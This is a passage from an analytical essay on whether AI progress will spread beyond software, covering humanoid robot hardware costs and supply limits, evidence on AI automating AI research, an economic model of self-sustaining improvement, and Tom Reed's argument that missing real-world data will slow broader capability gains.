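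A human operator's success is limited evidence too, because the operator has a lifetime's experience of how objects push back and may guess from the camera picture how hard an object is pressing on the gripper. A robot that learns from the recording sees the same picture but lacks that experience. So Tedrake may be right that current robots can physically do a great deal, and Brooks may be right that they will struggle to learn some of it without touch. The two claims conflict only if Brooks is also right that nothing else can substitute for touch data. So far, the evidence favours Tedrake on folding, sorting and packing, but it is much less clear for work that depends on the fingertips.

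A short demonstration also can't show that a robot would last. Bezold and colleagues report serious wear, wasted energy, overheating and too little dexterity in Fraunhofer's own tests of two-legged humanoids. The robots lost precision as their parts wore. Current batteries run a humanoid for about two to four hours, so it would have to recharge or change batteries at least once during an eight-hour shift.

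Safety can also limit where a capable robot works. Brooks advises staying three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid, because its motors can swing a metal leg hard if the robot falls. Doubling a robot's size in every direction multiplies its mass by eight, so a limb moving at the same speed carries eight times the energy. Even if a small robot is safe to stand beside, a full-size one may not be.

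### How many robots can factories build?

A part can limit what one robot can do or how many robots companies can afford to build. Bezold and colleagues make a strong case for the second kind of limit. They say the main reason today's humanoids can't work freely in varied factories is the effort of training them and the lack of data. This is surprising because they argue for European manufacturers to enter this market, so one would expect them to stress the importance of hardware. They blame hardware chiefly for high costs, poor reliability and slow growth in production.

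The study estimates what a European company would pay for parts in small quantities in 2026. Its figures leave out assembly, software and any savings from mass production. Hands are the largest expense, and the most sophisticated models easily cost more than $70,000. Fraunhofer IPA's *Hardware for humanoid robots* (2026), which announced the study, calls flexible hands the biggest bottleneck. High-quality motors and gears cost up to ten times as much as cheap ones that are good enough for a demonstration.

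These prices are hard to reconcile with those given elsewhere for a whole humanoid. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) lists an advanced class at $20,000 to $30,000 and an entry-level class at $8,000 to $10,000, and Tesla is aiming for about $20,000. A robot at those prices can't have the hands that Bezold and colleagues describe unless hands become far cheaper. Buyers of low-priced humanoids are probably getting simpler hands, less durable joints or both.

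Parts can be much cheaper when they already have a mass market. Katz built his actuator around a mass-produced $60 to $90 motor of the type used in large drones. The parts for each actuator cost about $300, between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost of the Cheetah's custom-made ones. All the hardware for his four-legged robot, including 12 of these actuators, cost less than one Cheetah actuator, and the robot could do a backflip. The cheaper design had drawbacks, including slack in the gears and a torque ripple of about 0.25 newton metres, equivalent to half a newton at the end of a half-metre arm. Katz found the ripple unimportant for walking but noticeable when people used the actuators to feel forces from a remote or virtual object.

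Some parts have no such mass market yet. Humanoids use precision screws to turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion, and making these screws requires high-precision grinding machines, which are in limited supply. Humanoids also need large numbers of precision bearings, which add cost and wear out. Most of their motors use permanent magnets, and the strongest types contain rare earths, whose processing is concentrated in China. A shortage of any of these would slow production even if the robots' software were ready.

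In P3's optimistic forecast, the humanoid market grows from $4 billion in 2026 to $30 billion in 2030. If buyers spent all $30 billion on robots at Tesla's target price, they would get 1.5 million robots that year, which would need 60 million actuators at 40 powered joints each. Several of the critical parts have never been made on an industrial scale, so manufacturers would have to expand production quickly, and they may hesitate until robot companies settle on a standard design. More than 100 developers are working on humanoids in China alone, and they and their foreign competitors still use very different motors, gears and hands.

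## Could automated AI research remove these limits?

Scarce robot data and slow experiments hold back AI systems that learn the way today's do. Many people in the AI industry expect to get round these limits even if skill at software never carries over to other work. AI research is largely programming, so models that program well enough could invent better learning methods. Systems built with those methods could then master the fields where AI is now weak. This is the most ambitious form of transfer through tools, because the tool would be a new kind of AI.

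### The case for automated research

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from the assumption that AI research consists largely of speeding up complex software, testing ways to train models and building the programs through which people use them. Much of this work is software engineering.

Once AI can do AI research as well as the best people, a company can run as many copies as its computers allow. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research estimates that fewer than 100 top researchers may be behind the biggest innovations today. A company could replace them with thousands or millions of AI researchers, and each generation could design a better one.

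The last step in the argument is that progress in AI research would spread to every other field. The best-known versions of this argument are *Situational Awareness*, an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that Aschenbrenner projects superintelligence by the end of the decade and that *AI 2027* projects it by 2027. In *AI 2027*, systems far better than the best humans at every cognitive task arrive within a year of the full automation of coding. Aschenbrenner describes data centres of automated researchers that improve their own methods until they can solve robotics too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into a decade.

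People who hold this view expect automated researchers to improve sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each example, where examples are scarce. Where attempts are slow or expensive, they expect automated researchers to write simulators. And where nobody can prepare a model for a job in advance, they expect automated researchers to build one that keeps learning after deployment, as a new employee does.

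### How much of the research does AI do now?

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The same month OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

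AI has improved fastest at the parts of research that a computer can check. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to the benchmark's ceiling 15 months later.

METR's study of Anthropic is the closest thing to an outside check. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The next table compares the study's findings with other measures.

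| Measure | Latest value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | 26% | Anthropic's own rating |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff who use its best internal model | 12 times that without AI | Staff's own estimates, collected by METR |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| The same, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | METR |
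| Length of real task that agents complete 80% of the time at OpenAI | about 16 minutes | Naam, from OpenAI's data |
| The same at Google | about 9 minutes | Naam, from Google's data |

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9 estimate. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but its estimate that AI accounts for most of it is much less certain. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, and Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

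METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other companies how to speed up.

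The staff's estimate of 12 times comes from informal polls and interviews. If it were accurate, something else, such as limited computing power for experiments, would have to be holding progress to about twice its old pace. But METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

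Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and still got only 16 minutes. Forecasts based on the Epoch Capabilities Index would predict 33 times as long, or almost nine hours. He also finds that the 80% figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's report that success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled to 46% between March and October. Both can be true if success rates fall only gradually as tasks get longer, because agents would then finish many long tasks but still fail too many short ones to reach 80%. How much those failures matter for AI research depends on how easily someone can spot them. A lab can test code meant to run faster and discard the versions that don't work, but a bad research direction is harder to rule out.

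The evidence on how well AI chooses research directions is mixed. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for the 2025 models. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on whole projects abandoned promising ideas within hours. Dwarkesh Patel expects this weakness to pass. He argues in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI has suddenly become good at, because both reward persistence and offer many easy discoveries that nobody has had time to make.

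### Would the process sustain itself?

Even full automation might produce only a short burst of progress if each discovery makes the next one harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback has to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Their condition comes down to

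r · u · c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. u is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of points the index gains when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by one. Cunningham and colleagues put c at about 6.5, so a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

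One estimate is that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. Each point on the index must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate how close AI has come, they used the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported from using Mythos Preview. Over roughly the same period, the index rose by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. That gives ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. They think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, so the real figure would be lower. They also expect u to be rising, because better models take over more of the work.

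The result depends heavily on r, as the next table shows. The first row uses the paper's values. The second uses a faster rate of past growth in research effort, which is plausible because OpenAI says the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. The third uses Anson Ho's higher estimate of efficiency growth, which the paper also cites.

| Efficiency grows each year by | Research effort grows each year by | Gain needed per index point |
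|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |

With the third row's numbers, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. In the newest survey, Anthropic's staff reported being twice as productive with the best internal model as they had been with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had also doubled, the gain per point would pass the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. But staff productivity is only one part of research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments.

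In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Imas and Garicano conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Two members of Cunningham's team are more cautious about ruling out a self-sustaining loop. In a note for METR (2026), they list many possible bottlenecks but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Their caution seems justified because r is so uncertain.

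The loop could also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose training has two necessary parts, each taking half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55% of what it was, and no improvement to that part can cut the total below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with choosing a new model design.

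In their model, AI could also get steadily better at AI research without getting much better at anything else, because the loop needs only the narrow skills that improve algorithms. Broader abilities could lag behind if they depend on data that the loop doesn't produce. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, and expect it to favour software, games and mathematics.

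### Reed's objection

Tom Reed makes the fullest argument that other abilities would lag behind. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he doubts that automated researchers confined to a data centre could produce AI that is good at everything. His title, *The Goodhart Singularity*, refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He thinks an AI that improved itself against benchmarks would get better at benchmarks, but not necessarily at the abilities they are meant to measure.

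1. Nobody, human or machine, becomes good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most kinds of work.
3. Better sample efficiency won't help, because for most of that work the data does not exist.
4. Simulation won't help either, because a simulator can't supply facts and preferences that nobody has recorded.
5. The data must therefore come from putting AI to work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

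Reed wrote this in May 2026 and warned readers that his claims were bombastic. Some of the steps hold up better than others.

### Practice and missing data

Reed supports the first step by pointing to how uneven AI skills are. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without being able to practise law. He argues that if reinforcement learning gave models general skill, AI companies would have shown this by now.

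The controlled experiments on training transfer mostly support him, since skills transferred best between similar fields. The strongest evidence against him is how quickly GPT-6 Astra learned ARC-AGI-3 games it had not practised, although it may have practised on similar ones. People also start new jobs with years of experience at reading, planning and dealing with others. Some practice seems necessary, but it needn't all be at the job itself.

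Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, bringing AI to its current level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He argues that most occupations are still in that position because they leave little data behind. For instance, no public archive records how people close an investment deal or negotiate with an armed group. Written advice is a poor substitute for such records. In his example, Claude gives fluent strategy advice for the card game Dominion but isn't a strong player.

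This is clearly true of physical work but less true of office work. Companies hold years of emails, contracts and spreadsheets, along with records of the results, but AI companies can't freely use them. Reed himself urges the owners of such data to use their bargaining power, which they would have only if the data existed. Developers can also pay to create missing data, as Generalist did with its recordings of people's movements. Reed accepts that an AI company might build its own factories and film the workers, but argues that progress would still be tied to the pace of the physical economy.

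### Can models learn from fewer examples?

If a task takes 100,000 examples to learn, a method that is 100 times as efficient needs only 1,000, but no gain in efficiency helps when there are no examples. Reed's third step is therefore correct for a model that finishes learning before it starts work.

Even where examples exist, it is unclear how quickly sample efficiency is improving. Researchers mostly measure algorithmic efficiency, and estimates of its improvement across the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. But these estimates measure savings in computing power. A developer who trains the same model with half the computing power may have used just as much data.

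Reed cites Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute much of the apparent progress in algorithms to better data. Filtering out bad text helps a language model a good deal, but filtering won't help a robot if nobody has recorded the movement it needs. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Ho and others, which found that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as adding data, implying that data need not run out. Both findings concern text, which was already plentiful, so neither shows how well a new method would work with only a few hours of examples from a factory.

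### Learning on the job

People usually learn a new job without a dataset prepared in advance. A trainee electrician watches a few installations, tries one under supervision and improves as mistakes come to light. The best answer to Reed's second and third steps is that an AI system that could learn this way would need access to the work, but nobody would have to collect examples of it beforehand.

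Today's models do this only to a limited extent. Their parameters normally stay fixed once they are in use, so anything a model learns from a job has to fit into the text it is working with or into notes it can read later. That was enough for Astra to learn short games, but agents on research projects lasting several days lost track of their instructions. Robotics companies claim that one demonstration is enough to teach a new task, but this remains unconfirmed.

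Reed doubts that automated researchers could invent a much better way to learn from experience. He argues that comparing methods requires testing them on a wide range of real problems, which a data centre lacks. But researchers can withhold a subject they already have data on, such as an unusual programming language, and count how many examples each method needs to learn it. They can repeat this with hundreds of subjects and have a computer do all the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 already rewards quick learning in this way, and scores on it rose steeply within months.

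Reed's doubt is more convincing for work that is very unlike anything on a computer. A method tuned on games, where each action has a fixed result, may be poor at learning from a customer who changes her mind or a drug trial whose results take two years to arrive. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI researchers will be less effective at making breakthroughs in this kind of learning than at making gains measurable on benchmarks. They also point out that a system built to raise benchmark scores might find by chance a way to learn efficiently during deployment, which would quickly broaden narrow progress.

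### What a simulator can't supply

One of Reed's two objections to simulation is that an AI with no access to the real task can't measure whether practice in a simulator is making it better at that task. Coding has a mild form of this problem, since project maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass a benchmark's tests.

The second objection draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. Reed argues that information about what buyers want doesn't exist until they choose between real products at real prices. He compares the problem to playing Twilight Imperium, a 12-hour board game. He prepares detailed plans for it, but they fail within minutes of playing against other people.

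This applies well to running a company or winning an election, where success depends on how other people respond, though surveys and small trials can reveal some preferences before a full launch. It applies much less to the physical and scientific work where AI is furthest behind. How a wet glass slips or a protein folds doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so the obstacles there are the cost of measurement and the remaining gap between simulation and reality. Reed says isolated AI could neither cure Alzheimer's disease nor manage a large company, but only managing a company depends on a market for its basic facts.

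### How slow would deployment be?

If Reed is right that AI has to learn from real work, the delay depends on how quickly companies can put it to work and collect the results. One commenter on his essay expects companies to start with industries where deployment is easy and build up general skill from there. Ten thousand copies of an office assistant would gain 400,000 hours of experience in a 40-hour week, about 200 years of full-time work for one person. The developer would need its customers' permission to use that experience, and would also need a way to combine it in one model.

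Running extra copies of an AI system doesn't shorten the wait for an outcome. The reply to an email it drafted may come within the hour, but it may take years to find out whether a factory plan it helped write was good. Reed doesn't rule out superintelligence, but he expects its arrival to depend on deployment and data collection, so faster AI research would bring it forward much less in robotics or laboratory science than in software.
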